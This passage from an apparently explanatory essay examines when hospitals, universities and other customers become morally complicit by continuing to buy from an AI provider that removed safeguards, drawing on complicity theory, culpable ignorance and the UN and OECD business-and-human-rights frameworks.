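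The principle may also hold partners accountable for too much. In Lawford-Smith's example, Manu clears a park so that his workmates can play rugby, by kicking picnickers' plates and spitting in their salad. Some of Kutz's statements imply that the workmates are accountable for this, which seems wrong. The hospital group would be in the workmates' position if the provider secretly bribed an inspector to get the health chatbot released on time. The group should be accountable for the early release it agreed to, but only the provider should be accountable for the bribe.

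### Knowing about it

In *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, Lawson (2011) thinks Kutz excuses too many people. Suppose three people stab a man, and any two of the wounds would have killed him. No single wound was necessary or sufficient for his death, yet all three attackers seem guilty of more than assault. Kutz can explain this because they acted on a common plan. But motorists who together change the climate have no common plan, and the lack of one doesn't reduce the harm to their victims.

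Lawson therefore requires knowledge instead of intention. On this view, people are accountable for a harm that results from many contributions if they knowingly contribute to it, even if their own contribution makes no difference. A hospital that has read about its provider's conduct could meet this condition as easily as a motorist could.

Some participants are still more to blame than others. Lawson borrows Kutz's example of a company that makes land mines. The shipping clerk may work twelve-hour shifts while the vice-president for sales comes in only occasionally, and the company needs both of them. But the vice-president is more to blame, because her job requires her to treat selling mines as a goal worth pursuing for its own sake, while the clerk only has to get packages to the right address. By this standard, a consulting firm that persuades its clients to adopt a provider's model is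 more deeply involved than a hospital that spends the same amount, because the firm succeeds only if the product spreads.

Lawson also accepts that someone can be implicated in a wrong without being blameworthy once all the circumstances are considered. People in rich countries can hardly avoid driving sometimes, and a driver's share of the blame is tiny. A hospital that needs its chatbot could offer a similar defence.

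It is hard to say who counts as a contributor. Lawson would blame someone who joins a genocide but fails to kill anyone, which is plausible because that person intended to kill. Motorists don't intend harm, and like the trawler crews in Petersson's example, they differ from everyone else only in what they help to cause. So Lawson's account works for ordinary customers only if paying the provider counts as a causal contribution, which makes it closer to the causal accounts than it first appears.

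### Roles that can't be carried out

In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz's argument about Miriam relies too much on psychology. Kutz thinks Miriam can't really go on believing that she only works in the lab, but some people deceive themselves very well. Pauer-Studer asks instead whether people's descriptions of their own jobs could be true in the organisations where they work.

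Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the courts that the SS set up to try its own members. Morgen prosecuted SS officers for corruption and for killings in concentration camps that went beyond official orders. He arrested the Gestapo chief at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders and persuaded a court to issue a warrant for Adolf Eichmann over stolen diamonds. He plainly didn't intend to take part in the worst crimes of the SS. After the war, he complained to an American interrogator that he too had been investigating war crimes. But a judge's work has to aim at justice, and no judge could do justice in a system whose highest judicial authority, Heinrich Himmler, had ordered those crimes. Morgen could not have been the kind of judge he said he was, and Pauer-Studer holds that this made him complicit.

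She rejects the simpler rule that everyone with a job in a wrongful organisation is complicit, because some people stay to undermine it. Her principle is that people can't escape the charge of complicity by claiming a role if their organisation makes it impossible to meet the standard that role requires.

No AI company is comparable to the SS, but the argument applies to anyone whose job is to make a provider safer. If a professor sits on a provider's safety board and the provider releases every model on schedule whatever the board finds, the professor can't honestly claim to be a safety adviser. The same goes for a hospital's own safety officer if the managers never let the officer turn down a product. The argument applies less to a hospital that only buys a chatbot, because the hospital doesn't hold a position in the provider's organisation or claim to.

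### Acting as though it were fine

Protesters who carry signs saying that silence is complicity are accusing people who may have neither intended nor caused the wrong being protested. In *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, J. L. A. Donohue argues that such people can be complicit because everyone has a duty to take reasonable care that their conduct doesn't give others false beliefs or confirm false beliefs they already have. A board member who knows that the company is doing something seriously wrong and says nothing fails in this duty. Donohue thinks this makes the board member complicit, even if speaking up would have changed nothing.

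Actions can mislead people, just as silence can. Friends won't believe that a man is a vegetarian if he regularly eats meat. On Donohue's view, anyone who helps with a wrong is acting as though it were permissible. Suppose Betsy drives Adam to a bank that he is about to rob. Helping him could be a reason to drive only if his plan were acceptable, so by driving she expresses that it is. Donohue needs this step to avoid arguing in a circle. If Betsy's driving expressed approval only because it made her complicit, that approval couldn't also explain why she is complicit.

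What an action expresses depends on the situation. If Betsy thinks eating meat is wrong but drives a man she hardly knows to pick up a hamburger, the drive probably expresses nothing about eating meat. Purchases, too, often express nothing about the seller's conduct. Lawford-Smith points out that people choose products because they have little money or a shop is nearby, and she thinks a purchase expresses forgiveness of the seller's conduct only if no such reason explains it.

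Betsy might also spend the whole drive explaining why robbery is wrong. Donohue thinks she would still be complicit, but that people disagree about the case because her speech and her driving send different messages. A simpler explanation is that the problem seems to be the driving itself, whatever it communicates. If Adam already agrees that robbery is wrong, nobody in the car has a false belief about it, but Betsy has still driven him to the bank.

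Expressing approval is therefore more plausible as one way of being complicit than as the only way. *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity* (Donohue, 2021) takes this more modest view, though the article on silence goes further. Even the modest view matters for customers of AI providers, because some give a provider little money but a lot of respectability.

### Three customers

Suppose a university, an insurer and a newspaper each pay a small fee to the provider that removed the safeguards for suicidal users from its consumer chatbot. All three know about the deaths, and the provider would behave the same way without any of them. The university's president announces a "safety partnership" on stage with the provider's chief executive. The insurer uses the model to sort claims and tells nobody outside the company. The newspaper uses the model to transcribe interviews and publishes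 editorials condemning the provider.

| | University | Insurer | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutz | Complicit if the joint project includes the consumer chatbot | Not complicit | Not complicit |
| Lawson | Complicit, and more than the others | Slightly complicit | Slightly complicit |
| Pauer-Studer | Complicit if the provider ignores its safety advice | Not complicit, since it claims no role | Not complicit, unless the contract forbids criticism |
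| Donohue | Clearly complicit | Unclear, because few people see what it does | Less complicit, if at all |

The university does worst on every account, except that Kutz's may not cover it if the partnership consists only of a discount and a photograph, because there would then be no joint project to take part in. Donohue better explains what is wrong with the announcement. The president has told parents and other universities that they can trust this company with safety, despite having good reason to think they can't.

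The insurer is the hardest case. On Donohue's view, it might, oddly, seem less complicit the better it hides what it does. But the provider and the insurer's own staff see the contract renewed each year, and the staff may conclude that nobody in charge minds about the deaths. Lawson's verdict seems about right: the insurer has a little to answer for, and could reduce it by telling the provider that it objects.

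The newspaper's editorials show that it knew about the deaths, so on Lawson's account it cannot plead ignorance. Yet most people would think better of it than of the insurer. Lawford-Smith allows that a purchase may stop signalling tolerance if the buyer sanctions the company in other ways, and hostile editorials are a sanction. Readers can still fairly ask why the newspaper keeps paying. If it explains that no other tool can transcribe Welsh, they can judge that excuse, but if it says nothing, continuing to pay undermines its editorials. The provider receives the same fee either way, so criticism can change what the newspaper's purchase signals but not any harm its money does.

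### Clean hands

Some people refuse to take part in a wrong because it conflicts with what they stand for. In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and speed up the work. Williams thought that telling George to accept simply because the outcome will be better fails to take his deepest commitments seriously.

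Critics call this kind of refusal self-indulgent, since George avoids personal involvement and other people may suffer as a result. In *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976), Williams agreed that some people care less about others than about being the sort of person who cares about others, and that this is a vice. But he denied that everyone who refuses to take part has it. George may be thinking about the weapons and what they do to people, and not about his own integrity at all.

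An organisation can have commitments of this kind if its purpose and rules include them. Suppose a suicide-prevention charity drafts its newsletter with the model from the provider that removed its safeguards. Leaving would change nothing, but it would be strange for this charity to carry on as before. The charge of self-indulgence is fair if its trustees talk only about how the contract would look to donors, but not if they talk about the people who died. It would also help to ask whether they would leave if nobody ever found out.

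Williams's reply is weaker when refusing harms someone else. If the charity used the model to answer calls at night and had no replacement, leaving would put callers at risk, and their safety matters more than the charity's consistency. Integrity is also a stronger reason for some customers than for others. A bank has no special commitment to preventing suicide, so keeping its contract wouldn't betray one.

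### Benefiting from the wrong

A customer can also gain from a wrong it did nothing to cause. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), Daniel Butt argued that people who benefit from an injustice may owe something to its victims, even if they never asked for the benefit. He reasoned that someone who condemns an injustice but insists on keeping the proceeds doesn't take it seriously.

In 1975, Robert Fullinwider described a case that supports the opposite view. A man comes home from a holiday to find that workers have repaved his driveway, because someone trying to cheat the man's neighbour had switched their instructions. The man has gained from a wrong, but he doesn't seem to owe anyone for it. Even if he owes nothing, the case does little to excuse AI customers, who choose their benefits and can often find out where they came from.

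It matters whether a customer benefits from a provider's wrongdoing or only from doing business with the provider. If a provider trained its model on writers' books without permission, everyone who uses the model benefits from that, because the books made it better. If the provider charges less because it spends almost nothing on safety, its customers benefit from the neglect. But a hospital that uses the provider's model gains nothing when the provider's companion app harms a teenager, so it has no benefit from that harm to give back.

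Leaving a provider is often the wrong remedy for having benefited from its wrongdoing. A university that stops using a model trained on stolen books gives the books' writers nothing. If it saved $20,000 a year by using that model, it would do more for them by paying some of the savings into a fund for writers. Customers who benefit therefore have a reason to compensate the victims, separate from any reason to stop supporting the provider.

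### Giving up computers too

De Fine Licht, who doubts that a single university's use of AI makes much difference, has another argument against people who think that taking part is wrong anyway. He replies that they would have to give up far more than AI. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Taking part in a seriously harmful system is wrong, whatever difference it makes.
2. If a university has a strong moral reason of this kind against something, it should ban it or restrict it heavily.
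3. Generative AI belongs to such a system. For example, some of the workers who moderate its training material earn as little as $1.50 an hour.
4. So a university should ban it or restrict it heavily.
5. But the materials in computers and servers also come from exploited workers and damaged environments.
6. So a university should ban or heavily restrict its computers as well.
7. A university that did this could hardly teach or do research, which is absurd.
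8. So the first or second premise must be false.

The second premise is the weakest. De Fine Licht himself describes the reason for restricting AI as pro tanto, meaning that it has weight but can be outweighed by other reasons. It would not be absurd for a university to have a strong reason to give up its computers and a stronger one to keep them. The argument refutes the view that taking part in a serious wrong is always forbidden, but not the weaker view that taking part needs a justification.

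Some philosophers would also question the seventh step. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* (2018) draws on Kant to argue that citizens of developed societies take part in systematic injustice despite their best efforts, because they have not yet created the practices and institutions they would need to avoid it. On this view, a university's inability to operate without taking part in wrongdoing is sad but not absurd. But if nearly everything a university buys makes it complicit, it can't use complicity alone to decide what to stop buying. Anyone who wants the university to leave an AI provider but keep its laptops has to name another difference between them.

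The seriousness of the wrong doesn't distinguish AI from computers very well. De Fine Licht mentions soil contamination and water pollution from mining in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Philippines, which are not minor harms. An AI provider may be doing something worse if it knowingly endangers suicidal users or if its research could cause a catastrophe. But someone whose main complaint about AI is low wages or energy use can't say that computers are obviously less objectionable.

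Closeness to the wrongdoing better separates unsafe AI providers from cobalt mines, since several companies usually stand between a university and a mine, while the provider that removed its safeguards may be the company that signs the university's contract. Closeness doesn't help with the complaint about low-paid workers, who may be as far from the university as the miners are. It is also easy to manipulate, since a university could add a step by paying the same provider through a reseller. De Fine Licht suggests that tools built on open-weight models are further from the original wrongdoing and so, on some theories, less tainted. The better reason to prefer them is that a university running such a model on its own machines may pay the developer nothing.

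The best reply is that the university can often buy a similar AI model from a less reckless company, whereas it can't buy a computer that contains no mined metal. This explains why it may keep its laptops but ought to change its provider. The consistency objection also has less force against switching providers, which would do students very little harm, than against the bans on students' use of AI that De Fine Licht is opposing. He thinks such bans would do most harm to the most vulnerable students and might leave a university with a genuine dilemma.

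If critics object to the race to build more powerful AI systems, their complaint applies to every leading provider, and the university could avoid them only by using a less capable model or none. Giving up chatbots would still be easier than giving up computers, since universities taught without chatbots until late 2022. But students would lose out, and they would lose more as employers came to expect them to know how to use AI.

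A university that takes this reply seriously has to apply it to its computers too. It can't do without them, but it could keep each one for six years instead of three. If it leaves an AI provider on principle, it has little excuse for not keeping its computers longer as well.

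## When continued use becomes blameworthy

A customer rarely decides only once whether to support an AI provider. A hospital might sign a contract, read something worrying a few months later, wait for the provider to explain itself, and eventually decide whether to renew. At each stage, the hospital knows more and has had longer to find a replacement. It can therefore be blameless when it signs and blameworthy two years later, even if neither its own behavior nor the provider's has changed.

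### Knowledge and control

Most philosophers make blame depend on control and awareness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). For the customer of an unsafe provider, this comes to three requirements:

- It knew about the provider's failure, or should have known.
- It knew that it was contributing something to the provider.
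- It had a reasonable alternative.

A hospital that buys its chatbot from a software firm may not know which provider built the model, but it can ask the firm.

The hospital can be blameworthy without being certain about the failure. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagined a man called Dorfman, who buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners, and kills his wife with it. Dorfman believed the powder was arsenic without good reason, so he didn't strictly know it, but he is still a murderer. Similarly, a hospital that believed an accurate report about its provider can't excuse itself by saying the report came from an unreliable website. A hospital that files a warning and forgets it is also usually to blame, much like a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the child the wrong food.

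Philosophers disagree about how precisely people must foresee a harm to be blamed for it. Some require a belief that the specific kind of event might happen, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. The looser requirement fits customers better. If a hospital knows that a provider weakened its safeguards to keep users talking, it has had enough warning, even if it never imagined any particular death.

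Customers are most likely to dispute that they had a reasonable alternative. Whether they did depends on how serious the failure is and how burdensome the alternative would be. Alternatives include steps short of leaving. A hospital that can't replace its chatbot can usually still complain, sign a one-year contract instead of a three-year one, or stop using the same model for nonessential tasks such as writing its newsletter.

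### Four states of mind

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for US state criminal laws, people act knowingly if they are aware of the relevant fact, recklessly if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't. Wilful ignorance, as Sarch (2019) defines it in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, requires a serious suspicion and a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps to check it.

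Buying a chatbot is not a crime, but the same words describe four hospitals that buy from the provider that removed its safeguards for suicidal users:

| State of mind | What the hospital does before buying |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Its committee reads the provider's own admission |
| Recklessness | It reads a well-sourced report, thinks it may well be true, and signs before a discount expires |
| Wilful ignorance | Its purchasing director suspects the truth, cancels the safety review and tells staff not to raise the subject |
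| Negligence | Nobody looks up the provider, though an hour's search would have found the report |

Wilful ignorance can be as blameworthy as knowledge. In Sarch's example, the head of a car company suspects that managers are faking emissions tests, but turns down an investigation and spends the money on a new headquarters. Courts may treat someone like this as if they had known, on the theory that they are as culpable as someone who did. Sarch thinks this is right only within limits, since someone can be wilfully ignorant while thinking there is only a 30% or 40% chance that their suspicion is true.

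How much the purchasing director is to blame depends partly on what the director would have done if the review had shown the provider was unsafe. If the director cancelled the review because a bad result would have stopped a product already promised to the board, the director would have kept the provider anyway and is about as much to blame as someone who knew. If the director cancelled it to pay for nurses, and would have dropped the provider on learning the truth, the director is less to blame. *Beyond Willful Ignorance* argues that merely reckless ignorance can also sometimes be as culpable as knowledge. A hospital that intends to hold the review but postpones it every year for five years might be an example.

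Negligence is more controversial. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two views of when people are to blame for their ignorance. Volitionists think they are to blame only if they realised that they ought to find out more. Attributionists think they are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Volitionists would excuse the hospital if nobody there ever thought of looking into the provider.

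The attributionist view works better for organisations, because their lack of concern is often in writing. If a hospital's purchasing form has forty questions about price and data security and none about harm to outsiders, the staff using it are unlikely to think of such harm. The hospital wrote the form, so it can hardly use the omission as an excuse.

Information about a provider's failure may also never reach the people who decide whether to keep using its product. Suppose a hospital's IT manager hears about the failure but keeps quiet because the chatbot is the manager's own project. Sarch argues that when employees culpably withhold information from colleagues, the law may treat the company as having known. That also seems morally right, at least where the hospital gave staff no safe way to raise a problem.

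### What a small buyer can find out

What a customer should have known depends on what it could have found out. Cen and colleagues mention the "accountability horizon", which is how little companies can see of a supply chain beyond the firms they contract with. The best evidence of how this affects people's sense of responsibility comes from Widder and Nafus's *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022). They interviewed 27 AI engineers from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and asked which ethical problems the engineers saw as theirs to deal with.

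The engineers readily accepted that AI could do harm, but usually thought that preventing it was somebody else's job. One who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines who can't stop a buyer from turning the pipes into gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation from existing parts, didn't take full responsibility for the parts because others had made them, and thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A manager at a virtual reality firm was glad that colleagues who dealt with customers let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

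Widder and Nafus don't think these engineers were making excuses. Engineers build software out of separate modules so that nobody has to understand all of it, and the same habit makes it natural to treat harm as the concern of whoever handles another module. One exception was a team that disliked a job tracking garment workers' movements and neglected it until the client gave up. The study is small, dates from before ChatGPT and covers engineers rather than buyers, so it can't show how often hospitals reason this way. But it shows that a software firm may honestly be unable to answer a hospital's questions about the model inside its product.

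Buyers' questionnaires have the same problem. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a 23-question form that American state and local governments send to firms selling them AI. They scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. The vendors described the intended use of their products fairly well, but 22 gave little or no information about training data and 21 reported no performance results. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Many vendors could not have answered fully because they had built on another company's model, and others treated the form as an advertisement.

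A legal duty to check doesn't help much if the supplier can refuse to cooperate. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year, but vendors can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reports that only 5% of employers posted the required reports. The rest probably include employers who didn't try as well as employers who couldn't.

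A small hospital can still find out a good deal:

| Question | How the hospital can answer it |
|---|---|
| Whose model is inside the chatbot? | Ask the software firm and put the answer in the contract |
| Does it answer our patients safely? | Test it on our own patients' questions, and again after updates |
| Has the provider harmed people or broken commitments elsewhere? | Read court filings, regulators' notices and independent safety grades |
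| What did the provider train it on? | Ask, but expect a vague answer |
| How careful is the provider's unreleased research? | Rely on outside evaluators |

Testing matters because suppliers' figures can be badly wrong for a particular hospital. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a widely sold model for predicting sepsis. It scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, far below the advertised performance. On that scale, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

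A small buyer's tests can miss rare dangerous answers. If a hospital asks a chatbot 300 randomly chosen questions and gets no dangerous answers, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the chatbot's answers are dangerous. At 100,000 questions a year, that could still mean up to about 1,000 dangerous answers. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test questions, more than most small buyers could check. The hospital should therefore have a nurse keep reading a sample of real conversations after the launch.

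American hospitals can't claim they were never told to check the AI tools they use. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits them, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance that calls for local testing and monitoring. The law firm Duane Morris summarises it as including audit rights and a process for reporting errors to suppliers. But the guidance mainly concerns how a tool performs in the hospital. A hospital could follow all of it and never learn about problems with its provider's companion app, so it also needs to follow news about the provider.

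### From signing to renewal

Suppose the hospital signs a two-year contract in January. Before signing, it should find out whose model it is getting, whether the software firm can swap that model for another, and how the provider handled its last serious incident. It should also ask for notice of model changes and safety incidents, and for the right to leave after a serious failure, because these terms are much harder to get once the contract is signed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) points out that cheap subscriptions and donated software often reach public bodies without any review. The hospital should spend an hour checking even a free trial, since staff may not want to give up a product they are used to. If it has done all this and found nothing alarming, it is not to blame if the provider later turns out to be reckless.

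In June, a newspaper reports that the provider removed safeguards for suicidal users. It names two former employees and quotes an internal memo. The report is a **credible warning** because it is specific, comes from people in a position to know and can be checked. An anonymous post claiming that the provider "doesn't care about safety" would not be one. The hospital should send the software firm and the provider written questions with a deadline, though it needn't leave because of one article. Meanwhile, it should read its own transcripts for conversations about self-harm and postpone any expansion. If it does nothing, its continued use becomes reckless, because it is disregarding a risk it knows about.

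In September, the provider admits that the report is true. Now that the failure is confirmed, the hospital should first find out whether its own patients face the same danger. If they do, it should switch off the affected function that day. If the failure affects only the provider's consumer app, switching off the hospital's chatbot overnight would protect nobody and might hurt patients. The hospital can then take some time, provided that it finds out what a replacement would cost and tells the provider that renewal depends on what happens next. Six more months of use are easier to defend if the hospital spends them moving to another model than if it spends them waiting for press coverage to fade.

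**The provider's response** then tells the hospital more than the failure did. Alexandra Frye, a consultant on responsible AI, argues in the Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* that even when a business couldn't have foreseen a harm, it owes quick repairs, open communication, fair compensation and changes that make a repeat less likely. A provider that did foresee the harm owes at least as much. Suppose the hospital starts out thinking that its provider is probably careful, and makes these guesses:

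| | Careful provider | Reckless provider |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's belief when it signs | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a serious failure during the contract | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of responding well to one | 90% | 20% |

To use invented numbers, the failure should raise the hospital's estimate of the probability that the provider is reckless from 20% to about 38%. If the provider then responds badly, the estimate should rise to about 83%. If it responds well, the estimate should fall to about 12%, which is lower than when the hospital signed the contract. These figures assume that the hospital can tell a real repair from a false claim of one, which is easier if the provider lets outsiders test the repair.

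If the hospital renews the contract after an inadequate response, it has much less excuse than it had for the first purchase. It was guessing about the provider's character then, and now it has seen how the provider treats people it has harmed. It has also had more than a year to find an alternative. The provider will reasonably take a renewal as a sign that its response was good enough. If the contract renews automatically, the hospital should put the cancellation deadline in somebody's calendar, because letting it pass also counts as choosing to renew.

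### Punishing honesty

Suppose two providers discover the same fault. One tells its customers within a week and fixes it. The other says nothing, and a journalist uncovers the fault eight months later. The first provider has treated its users much better, because they could protect themselves during those eight months. But until the journalist's report, only the first provider is publicly known to have had a failure. A hospital that drops any provider with a known failure may therefore end up with the provider that is best at hiding failures.

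If many customers behave like this, honesty becomes expensive. Let D be the share of its revenue that a provider loses if it discloses a failure, C the share it loses if it hides the failure and somebody finds out, and p the chance that somebody does. A provider that cares only about money will hide the failure if:

**D > p × C**

If a provider has a 20% chance of being caught hiding a failure and would lose half its revenue if caught, hiding the failure is more profitable than disclosing it once disclosure would cost more than 10% of revenue. Even if every customer would leave, the threshold is only 20%. Customers who push the cost of disclosure above the threshold do harm, because faults stay secret for longer and more people get hurt. One hospital has little effect on that cost, but it can help raise the chance of detection by insisting on a right to inspect.

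There is little direct evidence that customers have this effect. The vendors whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed held information back mostly because they worried that competitors would copy their methods, not that customers would punish them for accidents. A single anecdote fits the theory. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that answered frankly because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions weren't a "gotcha".

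Disclosing a failure shouldn't be enough to earn a provider forgiveness. A provider that knowingly removed safeguards did wrong even if it admits it, and one that discloses the same fault every year hasn't fixed it. A hospital that uses the provider can ask whether it would have left if it had learned of the failure from a journalist. If so, it may leave after a disclosure too, but otherwise it shouldn't treat the provider more harshly for having told the truth.

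### Excuses

Many managers who keep using an AI product because their competitors use it overestimate how many do. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of the 2,203 hospitals in a 2025 survey used generative AI in some form, but only 32% had a chatbot for patients. A hospital can evidently operate without a patient chatbot.

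Other customers' choices might still be evidence that a product is safe if those customers had checked it, but many probably hadn't. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found that about a third of hospitals using predictive AI neither tested most of their models for accuracy or bias nor monitored most of them after launch. Predictive models are an older kind of AI, but the same hospitals were probably no more careful with chatbots.

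Competition is a better excuse for a software firm that would go bankrupt if its rivals had a better model. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) discusses the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who noticed that people can escape individual liability by pleading ignorance, powerlessness or market pressure. Young therefore proposed a further kind of responsibility for everyone whose actions help maintain an injustice. On this view, the software firm may have a good excuse for not leaving its provider while its rivals stay, but no excuse for lobbying against rules that would bind them too.

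A hospital's contract with an unsafe AI provider usually obliges it to pay, but seldom to use the product as much as possible, and hardly ever to praise the provider at conferences. So the hospital can withhold most of its support other than payment. It may also be able to pay to end the contract early. If that would cost as much as employing two nurses, the hospital has a fair excuse for waiting, but only until the contract ends. The excuse is weaker if the hospital agreed to a five-year term for a small discount when the provider's record was already worrying.

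The choice of provider still matters even though no company got better than a C+ from the Future of Life Institute. Customers can avoid a provider with an F, just as diners can avoid the dirtiest restaurant in a town where every restaurant has failed its hygiene inspection. Poor grades across the industry are a reason to compare providers carefully, and perhaps to use less AI.

An institution that keeps using an unsafe provider may say that its systems depend on it. This is often true by the time anybody says it, and it can be a very good reason not to leave at once, but the dependence resulted from someone's earlier decisions.

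### Dependence of the hospital's own making

A drunk driver who can't brake in time is still to blame, because the driver chose to drink. The philosopher Holly Smith used the term "benighting act" for a similar choice that leaves a person ignorant later, such as throwing away a manual unread. A customer can give up control in the same way. Suppose the hospital dismisses the nurses who answered the phones, lets the software firm store appointment records in a format that no other product can read, and stops testing its fallback. In the third year, it can't leave the firm without hurting patients.

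The hospital is to blame for this only if it could have foreseen the problem when it made those choices. Even if it did not foresee that this provider would endanger suicidal users, any sensible buyer knows that it may one day need to leave a provider, because providers also raise prices, withdraw products and go out of business. If the hospital puts the chance of having to leave at 10% a year and the cost of a sudden switch at $2 million, it should be willing to pay up to $200,000 a year to avoid that cost. A fallback that costs $50,000 would be worth having even without any concern about complicity.

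The hospital may be right to renew even though it is to blame for its dependence. Its patients didn't dismiss the nurses, and they shouldn't go without advice at night because the board made a mistake. But the hospital should renew for as short a time as possible and use that time to get its records into a portable format and its fallback working. If it has done neither by the next renewal and makes the same excuse, it is to blame for that renewal as well.

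Patient chatbots may be easier to replace than hospitals assume. Richwine and colleagues found that 83% of hospitals with a patient chatbot got it entirely from sources other than the company that runs their patient records. Most could presumably switch chatbots without changing their records system, though a chatbot that also books appointments would take longer to replace.

### When no provider is safe

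If every available provider is doing something seriously wrong, the hospital can use the least bad one, use AI for fewer things, or do without.

Choosing the least bad provider is easiest when the providers are equally useful and one is clearly worse. When they are bad in different ways, a hospital has to decide which danger its money is more likely to increase.

Using AI for fewer things is often the most attractive option, because hospitals use it for so many. Those in the 2025 survey that used AI had put it to work on about nine of sixteen listed tasks, on average. Suppose the hospital pays its provider $1 million a year for four things:

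| Use | Yearly cost | Benefit to patients | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice at night | $200,000 | Large | No advice until morning |
| Writing up doctors' notes | $400,000 | Moderate | Doctors spend less time with patients |
| Billing | $250,000 | Very small | Older software does it for about the same price |
| Newsletters and posters | $150,000 | None | Staff write them |

If the hospital stopped using the AI for billing and newsletters, it would cut its payments to the provider by 40%, and patients would lose almost nothing. A hospital that says it can't do without its provider is usually thinking of the first row, but that excuse covers only the uses that patients need.

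Doing without AI altogether makes sense when the benefits are small or another method works nearly as well. A law firm that uses a chatbot to polish its emails could stop with little loss. If the hospital stopped, patients with chest pain might have to wait until morning, and those patients matter as much as the people the provider endangers.

Suppose the night-time service prevents five serious injuries a year. In the earlier example of a provider that expands one data centre at a time, a $1 million payment caused an expected 0.01 serious injuries a year. Even if the hospital counted harm to outsiders ten times as heavily, because they get nothing from the chatbot and never agreed to the risk, the benefit would still be fifty times the harm. With numbers like these, the hospital should keep the service.

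The answer could change if the provider's research carries even a small risk of catastrophe, or if a chatbot from a safer provider would prevent four of the five injuries. In the second case, staying would prevent only one more injury than switching, and the hospital would have to weigh that injury against the harm it could avoid by switching.

The figure of five injuries may also be too optimistic. The surveys show how many hospitals have adopted AI, but not whether their patients are any healthier. A hospital that justifies supporting a reckless provider by the benefit to patients should have measured that benefit. It could run the night-time service on alternate weeks for a few months, use the old phone line in the other weeks, and compare how many patients come to serious harm. If it finds no worthwhile improvement after a large enough trial, it should go back to the phone line.

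## What international standards and law expect of companies that use AI

Even when a hospital has good reasons to keep its chatbot, international standards still set out what it should do about harm that involves its suppliers. The European Union is turning some of those expectations into law. The main standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which date from 2011 and apply to companies of every size.

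### Three grades of involvement

Under the principles, a company can be involved in a harm in three ways. It causes the harm if its own activities bring it about. It contributes if its activities combine with someone else's to produce the harm, or if it helps or encourages someone else to cause it. It is directly linked if it neither causes nor contributes to the harm, but a business relationship connects the harm to its operations, products or services.

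The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the same grades in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). Due diligence here means the continuing work of finding, preventing and answering for harm. Each grade has its own duties, some of which involve leverage, a company's ability to change another company's conduct:

| Grade | Duty | Who owes remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Stop or prevent it | The company itself |
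| Contributes to it | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use leverage to reduce the remaining risk | The company, for its contribution |
| Directly linked to it | Use leverage to get the other company to stop or prevent it | The other company, though the linked company should press it to pay or repair |

A company's contribution to harm must be substantial to count. The OECD gives the example of a firm that sells software for monitoring workers, which can flag employees who often criticise their employer. A buyer with a record of union busting uses it to find and dismiss people it suspects of organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm, because the product was likely to cause it, had too few safeguards and went to a customer with a bad record. But if a university gets the same software for a study and then monitors its own staff without their informed consent, the seller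 has not contributed, because it had no reason to expect this.

A company's level of involvement in a harm can also change. In another of the OECD's examples, a firm developing a tool to detect skin cancer buys labelled images from a supplier whose workers have to look at graphic pictures and get no psychological support. The firm is directly linked to the harm those workers suffer. If it keeps buying and does nothing about their conditions, it may become a contributor.

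The firm's grade can change in the second year even though it pays the same amount as in the first. The best explanation is that a customer who knows about the conditions and never complains gives the supplier a reason to leave them as they are. If so, the change should depend on how much the customer's silence influences the supplier. A hospital that provides one in every 35,000 dollars of a provider's revenue could stay silent for years without making a substantial contribution to the harm. It would be failing in its duty to use what leverage it has, but it might never owe the victims a remedy. The OECD doesn't say how long a company can do nothing before its grade changes.

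### The hospital, the software firm and the cloud host

Suppose one cloud company hosts everything the provider runs, including the model inside the hospital's chatbot. For the four kinds of wrong that critics have in mind, the grades come out roughly like this:

| Wrong | Hospital | Software firm | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice | Causes it or contributes | Contributes if its design played a part, otherwise linked | Linked |
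| The provider's companion app harms a teenager | Probably not involved | Probably not involved | Linked, or contributes if it knowingly keeps a dangerous app running |
| The provider's research endangers everyone | Probably not involved | Probably not involved, unless it is large enough to spur the research on | Linked, or contributes if it supplies computers for research it can see is reckless |
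| A labelling firm exploits workers who helped to train the model | Linked | Linked | Linked if it sells the model |

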